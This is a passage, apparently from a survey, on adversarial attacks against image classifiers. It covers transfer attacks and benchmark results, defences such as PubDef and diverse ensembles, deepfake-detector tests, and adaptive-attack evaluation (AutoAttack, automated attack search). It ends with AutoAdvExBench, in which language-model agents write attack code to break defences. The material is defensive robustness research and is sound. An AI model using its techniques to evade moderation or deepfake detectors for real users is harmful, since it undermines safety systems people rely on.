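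It is less clear that the fixed models still contribute much. Zhang and colleagues also attacked another adversarially trained Inception v3, apparently the earlier one with single-step training. RAP fooled it on 31.9% of images and the ensemble-trained version on 18.2%, so the fixed models seemed to lower the attack's success rate by almost 14 points. Zhang and colleagues' own attack fooled the two networks on 73.2% and 75.1% of images, respectively, so the ensemble-trained version no longer had an advantage. With three other surrogates, the ensemble-trained version did better under that attack, but only by about 2 to 4 points. Most of the remaining benefit against the strongest transferred attacks therefore seems to come from adversarial training in general.

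### Attacks compared under equal settings

Researchers who propose a new attack choose which existing attacks to compare it with and how to configure them. Wang and colleagues reviewed over 100 transferred attacks and tested them under common settings. They used 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The surrogate was usually ResNet-50, and most untargeted attacks ran for ten steps.

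The table gives some of their success rates. All the attacks after the first row include momentum. OPS, from 2025, averages over many random transformations and perturbations of the picture. The guided denoiser is by Liao and colleagues. The DiffPure defence adds noise to a picture and has an image generator reconstruct it before classification. The network in the last column was adversarially trained with Wong and colleagues' fast method.

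| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Guided denoiser | DiffPure | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 36.5% | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and resizing | 71.0% | 27.5% | 42.0% | 19.9% | 41.4% |
| Momentum and shifting | 57.9% | 15.3% | 25.4% | 32.3% | 41.7% |
| Momentum and skip connections | 73.2% | 18.9% | 25.3% | 15.0% | 41.3% |
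| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 60.9% |

Momentum and resizing each improve on the row above in every column. Shifting adds nothing on VGG-16 but more than doubles the momentum attack's success on DiffPure. This may be because blurring the gradient produces coarser patterns, which are harder for DiffPure to remove. The skip-connection method works best on VGG-16 and helps only slightly on ViT, which has a very different design.

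The success rates in the last column include mistakes that the adversarially trained network would make on the unaltered picture, because Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success. They don't report the network's error without an attack, but one weak attack elsewhere in the benchmark scored 38.4%. Most of the 40% in the first five rows is therefore probably ordinary error, and those attacks may have fooled the network on very few additional images. OPS clearly fooled it on more images. The highest figure for this network, 70.8%, came from a method that retrains the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect how real images are distributed. Making the network give a particular wrong label remained much harder. Nearly all the targeted attacks did so on at most 0.3% of images, although OPS succeeded on 45.2%.

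Many attacks published as improvements did worse than earlier ones in the comparison. VMI-FGSM, an established method that adjusts each gradient using the gradients at nearby points, had an average success rate of 52.7% across the benchmark's 13 models and defences. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it, 10 had a lower average. The best gradient-based attack, MEF, reached 77.5%. These averages overstate transfer a little because they include ResNet-50 itself, which nearly every attack fools. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers leave out strong earlier methods. For example, some papers on image transformations compare their attack only with gradient-based ones, which tend to be weaker.

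They point out other problems that can make an attack look better than it is:

- Some researchers test on old versions of standard networks. The current ResNets in torchvision, a widely used library, had more varied training images and are harder to fool.
- Some keep the adversarial examples as exact decimal numbers. A real attacker normally has to save an image file, which rounds every value to one of 256 levels.
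- Many recent attacks compute far more gradients per image than the methods they beat, and their authors don't always report the cost.

Wang and colleagues also advise against ranking attacks of different types, because an attacker can combine them. The table is most useful for seeing what each change adds to the momentum attack.

### Adversarially trained models as surrogates

The attacks described so far mostly use surrogates with ordinary training, but Awad and colleagues also tested adversarially trained surrogates. They adversarially trained 36 network designs and collected ordinary versions of the same designs. For the transfer test, they used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with both versions of each. They computed the attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class, at 16/255. Their attack combines momentum with gradients averaged over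 20 versions of the picture, from almost black to full brightness.

The table gives the average accuracy of the eight targets in each column.

| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Attacks from ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by about 16 points, while attacks from adversarially trained surrogates lowered it by 51. For ordinary targets, the drops were 45 and 52 points, respectively. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered more when the target was adversarially trained.

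Awad and colleagues trained their networks for a budget of 2/255 and attacked them at 16/255, eight times as much, so the 13.16% does not mean that adversarial training failed at its purpose. In the same paper's white-box tests with a 20-step PGD attack, the average accuracy of the eight adversarially trained targets fell from 36.4% at 2/255 to 10.1% at 5/255, so low accuracy at 16/255 is to be expected. It is more surprising that the targets kept 48% against ordinary surrogates. The most plausible explanation is that those surrogates led the attack towards features that the targets barely used.

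The test doesn't show how much harm an adversarially trained surrogate would do within the budget the target was trained for. It also doesn't cover targets trained for larger budgets, such as the 4/255 models on RobustBench. A stronger attack was available and might have lowered all four averages, since a version of the attack used in the test averaged 47.9% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, below VMI-FGSM.

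Against ordinary targets, an ordinary surrogate often worked better than an adversarially trained one when the surrogate and target had closely related designs. Attacks made using an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the accuracy of the larger EfficientNet-B7 to 14.35%, while those made using an adversarially trained B0 reduced it to only 22.90%. The same was true of a pair of DenseNets and a pair of ViTs. An attacker who knows the target's design might therefore prefer an ordinary surrogate from the same family, but someone attacking a commercial service whose design is unknown would probably do better with an adversarially trained one.

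These results differ from those of Tramèr and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks made poorer surrogates than ordinary ones in 2017, because the two kinds of adversarial training affected the surrogate's gradient differently. Single-step training had masked the gradients of the 2017 networks, so single-step attacks computed on them were weak against every network. Awad and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, and their networks' 36.4% accuracy under PGD at the training budget suggests real robustness, which plain FGSM training had not produced. An attacker who follows the gradient of a robust network has to damage features that matter for recognising the object. In one example, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Other networks are more likely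 to rely on the head, body and legs too.

The difference in attacks may also have contributed. The 2017 comparison used a single-step gradient attack, the kind that gradient masking disrupts most, while Awad and colleagues used a multi-step attack with momentum. A developer choosing surrogates for a test should therefore first check them for gradient masking, for instance by comparing single-step and multi-step attacks on each surrogate.

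*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing improves transfer when the surrogate has ordinary training but can reduce it when the surrogate is robust. Most of the reduction came from the change of size. A developer who adds resizing to every test attack could underestimate what an attacker could achieve with a robust surrogate and no resizing.

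## Defences aimed at the attacks outsiders can make

Training on PGD attacks prepares a classifier for an attacker who knows its parameters, but usually lowers clean accuracy by several points. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that an operator can avoid most of this loss by training only against the attacks that other security measures cannot stop. Their method, PubDef, trains a classifier on attacks transferred from public models. It builds on ensemble adversarial training, but uses multi-step attacks, chooses the fixed models more carefully and includes no attacks on the model being trained.

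### What other security measures leave open

Secret parameters rule out white-box attacks, and other measures hinder query attacks, but neither stops an attack transferred from a public model. PubDef complements them by defending against these transfer attacks. Slides by Sitawarin and colleagues present the three protections as a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer covers holes in the others.

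The argument rests on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- The parameters stay secret. An attacker may be able to extract them if the classifier runs on customers' own devices. Sitawarin and colleagues cite research on Google's phishing-page filter and Tesla's Autopilot.
- The attacker cannot run a query attack. This is plausible if one failed attempt exposes the attacker, but less so on a site with free, anonymous accounts or a query detector that attackers know how to evade.
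- The attacker does not train a surrogate. A well-funded attacker could collect pictures and pay people to label them, or let the target do the labelling, as Papernot and colleagues did.
- The attacker stays within a per-pixel budget. Inverted colours and stickers fall outside it.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further, arguing that most real applications may have no immediate need for robust models because other design choices could remove the risk.

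### Attack and defence as a game

Under these assumptions, the attacker chooses a public model and an algorithm to run on it, so 24 models and 11 algorithms give 264 options. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game in which the defender wants high accuracy on the attacked images and the attacker wants low accuracy.

In the simple version, the defender trains one specialised classifier against each attack, then chooses which of them will classify the picture. With two attacks, each specialist might score 95% under its own attack and 50% under the other. A defender who always uses the same specialist gets 50%, because the attacker picks the other attack. Tossing a coin to choose the specialist gives 72.5% on average, whatever the attacker does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a game like this has a best random mix for each side, and linear programming can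 find it.

Sitawarin and colleagues calculated the expected accuracy for a case with four public models and PGD as the only attack algorithm. It was 73.0% when the attacker and the defender each chose optimally among their four options.

In the second version, the defender may train any classifier at all, including one that learns from every attack:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ L(θ, x, y) + Σ_i π_i L(θ, x_i, y) ]

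Here x_i is the picture perturbed by option i, and π_i is the probability that the attacker uses that option. With equal probabilities, a single classifier scored 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% under the four attacks. An attacker who knows which attack works best can reduce its accuracy only to 90.4%, compared with 73.0% from mixing specialists.

With this improvement, the payoff is no longer linear in the probabilities, so the minimax theorem's guarantee does not apply, and no efficient method is known for finding the best strategies. Equal weights are only a reasonable starting point. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried giving more weight to whichever attacks were currently doing the most damage. This made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy to 63.0%, from 58.6% when one attack was drawn at random for each batch.

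### Choosing public models by how they were trained

Training against every public model would take a lot of computation, so the defender needs a small set that represents the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a model was trained mattered more than its architecture. They sorted public models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with a per-pixel limit, adversarial training with a limit on straight-line distance, and training to cope with corruptions such as noise.

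The defender starts with the most robust public model from each of the last three groups and any ordinary model. The defender then measures accuracy under attacks from all the other public models. If another model in the same group produces a more damaging attack, it replaces the original choice. This led to one replacement each for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and none for CIFAR-10. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 had only three groups, because suitable models trained with a straight-line limit were hard to find.

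On CIFAR-10, the full set of four gave 88.6% accuracy under the most damaging attack. Removing a group had very different effects:

| Group left out of training | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% |
| Adversarial training, per-pixel limit | 80.6% |
| Adversarial training, straight-line limit | 60.1% |
| Corruption training | 56.9% |

Choosing one model at random from each group gave 77.3% on average, while choosing at random without ensuring that every group was included gave 62.9%. Using 8, 12 or 24 models instead of four raised robust accuracy by only about one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. As with ensemble adversarial training, extra models help little once the set is varied enough.

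The developer can generate all the attacks before training starts. Sitawarin and colleagues made four perturbed versions of each picture for each public model. For a 50-epoch run, they estimate that the whole process takes as long as 26 epochs of white-box adversarial training. The developer can reuse the same attacks for later models.

### Results against 264 transferred attacks

The test used 24 public models for each set of images, half with ordinary training and half with some kind of robust training. The table compares PubDef with the most robust RobustBench model of the same architecture. "Worst case" means accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 attacks. Undefended networks scored 0% in the worst case on all three sets.

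| Test set | Clean, undefended | Clean, adversarially trained | Clean, PubDef | Worst case, adversarially trained | Worst case, PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

Sitawarin and colleagues also report 62% for ImageNet, from a version that weighted all the attacks equally. An attacker who could pick the best attack for each picture might do more damage than the table shows.

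The small loss of clean accuracy is the strongest part of the result. The lead in robust accuracy on ImageNet is probably exaggerated, because the 24 public models include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that appears to be the comparison network. If so, attacks computed on that model are white-box attacks on the comparison network. That network's 36.2% robust accuracy is close to the 34.96% that RobustBench reports for its most robust ResNet-50 under white-box attacks. The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to have the same problem. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not, and PubDef leads there by almost 20 points.

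For an operator who downloads a robust model and deploys it unchanged, white-box accuracy is the right comparison, since attackers can download the model too. An operator who trained a similar network privately should do better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) found that transferred attacks at 4/255 lowered the accuracy of defended ImageNet models by at most about 8 points on average. Subtracting 8 points from 63.0% gives a rough estimate of 55%. PubDef would still be ahead, but only because its clean accuracy is so much higher.

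PubDef stayed fairly accurate against attacks from public models and algorithms that were not used in its training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the worst attack used in training and 88.6% under the worst of the others. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 70.6% and 63.0%. However, the developers had measured attacks from all the public models when choosing which to train on, so the "unseen" models were not wholly independent. Attacks computed on four surrogates at once were no more effective than those computed on the best single surrogate, and left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 91.7%.

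Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef generalises because transferred attacks occupy only a small part of the space of perturbations the budget allows. They compared the directions of all 264 perturbations of each CIFAR-10 picture. The average cosine similarity was about 0.23 between attacks from the same group of adversarially trained models, while random directions would typically give about 0.02. The explanation is less convincing for attacks from ordinary surrogates, where the average was only 0.04.

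The newest of the 11 algorithms dates from 2022, so they do not include OPS, the 2025 attack that transferred so well in other tests. PubDef could lose accuracy against a newer algorithm, as ensemble adversarial training did, if the new perturbations are unlike those from PGD.

### Attacks that PubDef does not cover

A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warned that a defended model can look robust to transferred attacks only because its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's. PubDef deliberately uses that difference, so its operator depends on keeping the parameters secret.

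Outsiders can also use query attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues ran Square Attack with 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, then repeated it with random noise added to every picture the classifier received. The noise makes it harder for the attacker to tell whether a small change to the picture has helped.

| Classifier | Noise level | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 96.3% | 0.2% |
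| Adversarially trained | None | 85.3% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.02 | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | None | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6% | 75.6% |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 79.8% |

With enough noise, PubDef slightly outperforms adversarial training on both measures. But the noise lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by 7 points and the adversarially trained network's by almost nothing, so using it to protect against queries removes much of PubDef's main advantage. An operator who can block query attacks by other means avoids this loss of accuracy.

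### Ensembles whose members err differently

Another approach is to deploy a voting ensemble and train its members to make different mistakes.

DVERGE, from 2020, trains each member of an ensemble on adversarial examples made from the other members. An extra term in the loss encourages the members to compute different intermediate features from a picture. TRS, from 2021, instead penalises the cosine similarity between each pair of members' gradients, and the length of each gradient. These correspond to the two factors in Demontis and colleagues' formula for transferred attacks, except that TRS reduces only the cosines between members of its own ensemble.

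Sitawarin and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 against the same 264 attacks.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| One adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |

Making the ensemble members differ gave some protection, but most of the robustness came from adding adversarial training. Even then, neither ensemble matched the single adversarially trained model. Earlier evaluations had favoured the ensembles, and the developers of a rival method ran this comparison. On CIFAR-100, however, TRS with adversarial training beat the single model by 39.1% to 32.8%, although that single model may have been tested against white-box attacks.

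An attacker with a public surrogate can exploit what that surrogate shares with the ensemble, no matter how much its members differ from one another. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore tried a variant of TRS that pushes one new model's gradients away from those of fixed public models. It reached 49.9%, better than ordinary TRS but far below PubDef, which trains directly on the transferred attacks.

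### When surrogate and target have different training

In most of these tests, the surrogate and target were trained on the same standard image dataset, but a real attacker may not know what data the operator used. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) examined how much an attack weakens when the two models differ in dataset source, model architecture or class balance, the three factors covered by the acronym.

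The researchers collected pictures for three two-way tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), once through Bing and once through Google. For each collection they trained AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11 at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, making 72 models. Gradient-based attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture. When the architectures differed, many of these attacks had almost no effect, and simple edits such as adding a black square more often did better. Across all cases, the simple edits did better in about a quarter of the comparisons.

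Attacks on the men-or-women task easily made a target trained on a 20/80 class split mistake the rarer class for the common one, but the reverse was very difficult. A moderation classifier trained on few banned pictures and many harmless ones would therefore be weakest against attackers trying to pass off banned pictures as harmless.

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) added nine forms of adversarial training to this set-up, giving 240 target models for each task. Adversarial training made the target easier to fool in 20.53% of comparisons. Of these failures, 72.53% involved weak attacks, which had fooled the ordinary model on at most a fifth of images. Across all the failures, the attack's success rate rose by an average of 36% of its original value, which would turn 10% into 13.6%.

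Marchiori and colleagues found the largest shares of failures, 32.00% and 28.70%, in two cases where both architecture and class balance differed. Large shares are expected there because each case contains a quarter of all surrogate-target pairs. Regrouping their figures gives the approximate failure rates below.

| Surrogate compared with target | Share of all pairs | Share of failures | Approximate failure rate |
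|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 33% | 19% | 11% |
| Different architecture | 67% | 81% | 25% |
| Same dataset source | 50% | 52% | 21% |
| Different dataset source | 50% | 48% | 20% |
| Same class balance | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| Different class balance | 75% | 76% | 21% |

Only architecture made a clear difference. Training on attacks from other architectures, the method most like PubDef, caused fewer failures than average and barely changed performance on clean images. Training only on FGSM examples caused the most failures.

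These results are weak evidence about standard PGD training. Adversarial examples made up only a fifth of each training set, and most of the nine methods used examples prepared in advance instead of recomputing them as the model changed. The perturbations were also large (ε = 0.2 in the FGSM and PGD versions), and all the surrogates had ordinary training.

### A test on deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as real or manipulated. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors on the FaceForensics++ collection, then attacked them with pictures from that collection and from another, Celeb-DF-V2. They used FGSM, PGD and an attack designed for deepfake detectors, all at 9/255, and kept the classes balanced. The table gives average success rates.

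| Attacks used in training | Familiar pictures, same architecture | Familiar pictures, different architecture | New pictures, same architecture | New pictures, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, one surrogate | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several surrogates | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| All three, one surrogate | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
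| All three, several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar pictures, training against several surrogates helped especially when the attacker's architecture differed from the target's, which supports the idea behind PubDef. On pictures from the other collection, almost all of the benefit disappeared, and most forms of adversarial training made the success rate slightly worse.

Serrano and colleagues describe the last two columns as a mismatch between attacker and defender, but the surrogates and targets were all trained on FaceForensics++. The pictures under attack changed instead. The detectors were already less accurate on Celeb-DF-V2, and the success rates count every wrong answer, including mistakes the detectors would have made without an attack. The columns therefore show that the protection did not carry over to unfamiliar pictures, a serious problem for a service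 that receives them every day. They do not measure the effect of training an attacker's surrogate on different data.

The 1.1% in the first column is also less impressive than it looks. Serrano and colleagues call it a white-box result, but they computed the attacks on the original detectors, before adversarial training. Someone with the retrained detector's parameters could compute a new attack against it.

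### Whether to reveal a defence

Fenaux and colleagues studied whether announcing a defence helps attackers, in the simplest case, where the attacker learns only whether the target has one. They gathered 98 undefended and 92 defended models, of which 181 worked with all nine transferred attacks tested. The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives average error rates, with the defended surrogate being the one of medium robustness.

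| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 26.83% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 21.28% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 32.38% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 32.56% |

Attackers did best when their surrogate matched the target. Awad and colleagues found that defended surrogates worked better even against ordinary targets, but they allowed changes of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also report that the size of the allowed change strongly affects the results. At 16/255, PGD attacks built on a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. At 4/255, PGD attacks built on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images.

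Fenaux and colleagues then compared two games. In the first, both sides choose at the same time whether to use a defended model. In the second, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. For one momentum-based attack on ImageNet, the target's error rates were:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

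A defender who must reveal which model is in use should choose a defended one. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender does best by using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The attacker then cannot be sure which surrogate to use, and the expected error rate falls by 0.34 points to 36.07%. Revealing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, revealing the choice made no difference on CIFAR-10 and raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet, or 9 of the 5,000 test images.

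This small disadvantage of openness arises only if an open defender must always use the same type of model. An operator could instead announce that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time, without revealing when. By the minimax theorem, the attacker would gain nothing from the announcement. An attacker who can upload two versions of a picture, one made with each kind of surrogate, has even less need to know which type of model is in use. Secrecy helps more if attackers guess the type wrongly. On CIFAR-10, the best attack added 17.19 points of error to defended targets when it used a defended surrogate, but only 4.61 points when it used an undefended one.

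Revealing how a defence works could matter more, but Fenaux and colleagues did not test that. For PubDef's worst-case figures, Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the defence and picks the most effective public model and algorithm, so publishing the list of models used in training would not invalidate those figures. It could still help someone design a new attack.

Secrecy protects some defences very little. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. Attacks computed through a different, public purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at 4/255. In the equivalent test, attacks transferred between adversarially trained classifiers succeeded only 5.8% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the attacker in the purifier test had the exact classifier and lacked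 only the purifier. An operator who keeps both private should be harder to attack, but cannot rely on hiding the purifier alone.

Newer purifiers may have different weaknesses. *MAPE* (2026) removes perturbations computed on several source models and can protect different classifiers without retraining. Its tests included VGG-19 and a vision transformer that played no part in its training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not include MAPE among their eight purifiers, so their result does not show whether an attack made through another purifier would get past it.

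## Automated search for attacks that break a defence

Several defences, including the denoiser that won the NIPS 2017 competition, looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically against them. Developers want to find such attacks before outsiders do. Experts can search by hand, but this is slow, so researchers have tried to automate more and more of the work.

### Why each defence needs its own attack

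An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attacker should start only after the developer has specified the defence completely. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to design a new attack.

Attacks can be much more effective when the attacker knows the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two defences that need little compute on AI agents that look at images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

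Developers often test a defence with an adaptive attack but miss one that breaks it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used well-known techniques to break all 13 defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of these defences had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common mistake in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one.

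For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and code for signs of weakness, wrote a loss function, chose an algorithm to optimise it, and then repeated the process using what they had learned. One of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the classifier's scores change abruptly and the gradient is useless. An attack can get around this by estimating a gradient from the scores. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated.

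Breaking defences by hand depends on a few experts and on the developers' cooperation. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) describes a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line of the evaluation code reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. The developers added a component, but another one-line change broke the new version. Carlini waited more than six weeks for the next fix, which also failed after a one-line change. The original paper had reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). This was a warning sign, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so a competent attack should never raise accuracy.

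### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced a test that developers can run without choosing any settings. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **APGD with a different loss** aims at each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn.
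- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, using the same nine labels.
- **Square Attack** uses only the model's scores and sends up to 5,000 queries.

Ordinary PGD can make a weak model look robust if the tester picks a poor step size. APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the highest loss found has stopped rising, APGD halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

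The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the cross-entropy gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the model's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing a single label. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) is unaffected by such scaling:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

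Here z_y is the correct class's score, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest scores. If the scores are 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. But the second class's probability falls from 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that pushes the classifier towards a particular label.

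Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the developers had used an attack with 180 restarts.

The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Cross-entropy attacks barely affected the defences by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Pang and colleagues (2020), but other attacks affected them more.

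| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 83.34% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

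AutoAttack is less reliable when a defence adds unusual components to the classifier. Three of its attacks need gradients, so a rounding step can disable them and leave only Square Attack. Defences with random components need a separate version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB. AutoAttack is also not designed to evade detectors that reject suspicious images.

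### Assembling attacks from parts

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, measured how much these gaps matter. They noticed that experts build adaptive attacks from the same parts, so they wrote a program to search for good combinations of them. The program chooses an attack algorithm and its settings, a loss function, and changes that make the network easier to attack. For instance, it can remove a layer, or use a smooth approximation to compute a gradient for a step that doesn't have one. It computes attacks on the altered network, then tests the resulting images on the original.

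The search works as follows:

1. Try each possible change to the network with a standard attack, and keep the best.
2. Test 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images, using earlier results to choose later combinations.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and test again, until one attack is left.
4. Set aside the images that this attack fools, and search for another attack on the rest. Stop after three attacks.

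On 10 of 24 defences, the program lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. The table shows four of the 24, all tested on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Attack found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust adversarially trained model | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Another adversarially trained model, with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Classifier with JPEG compression and distorted scores | 15.27% | 5.24% |
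| Classifier with a detector | 77.64% | 26.87% |

The search never lowered accuracy by more than 0.08 points on five adversarially trained models from RobustBench. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for models that differ from ordinary ones only in their training. By contrast, without its JPEG compression and distorted scores, the classifier in the third row had 5.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, so these two components provided almost none of the 10 points they seemed to add.

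The figure for the detector comes from a sequence of eight attacks; the usual three attacks left 39.54% accuracy. The detector's designers had reduced accuracy to 31.6% with attacks they built by hand. Against another detector, the program selected a weak attack, which worked because it didn't produce the overconfident predictions that the detector checked for. This attack left 3.07% accuracy, while an attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to zero.

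Some models appear more robust than they are because attacks on them are given too little time. An adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model had 64.91% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 63.56% under an attack found with the usual time limit. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per image, accuracy fell to 17.70%. Finding the attack took 26 hours on one consumer graphics card, and running it took another 38.

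Other researchers have automated the choice of attacks in similar ways. For example, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) built collections from AutoAttack's components. Code quality matters too. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found that only a few outperformed the rest. All these programs need people to supply the components. In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought that inventing new kinds of attack could not be fully automated.

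### Agents that write attack code

A language model can write a new attack for each defence instead of choosing from a fixed set of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents do this. An agent is a language model that can read and write files, run code and use the results to decide what to do next.

The agent is given the defence's source code, a correct function for classifying images with it, and 1,000 images. It is also given the paper describing the defence, though this didn't help in early trials. It has to return 1,000 perturbed images within a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. There is no limit on time, cost or failed attempts.

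A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. An attack that returned the images unchanged would leave average accuracy at 85.8%. A perfect score may be impossible under this rule because some defences work. For instance, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, which is just over half, so it would not count as broken.

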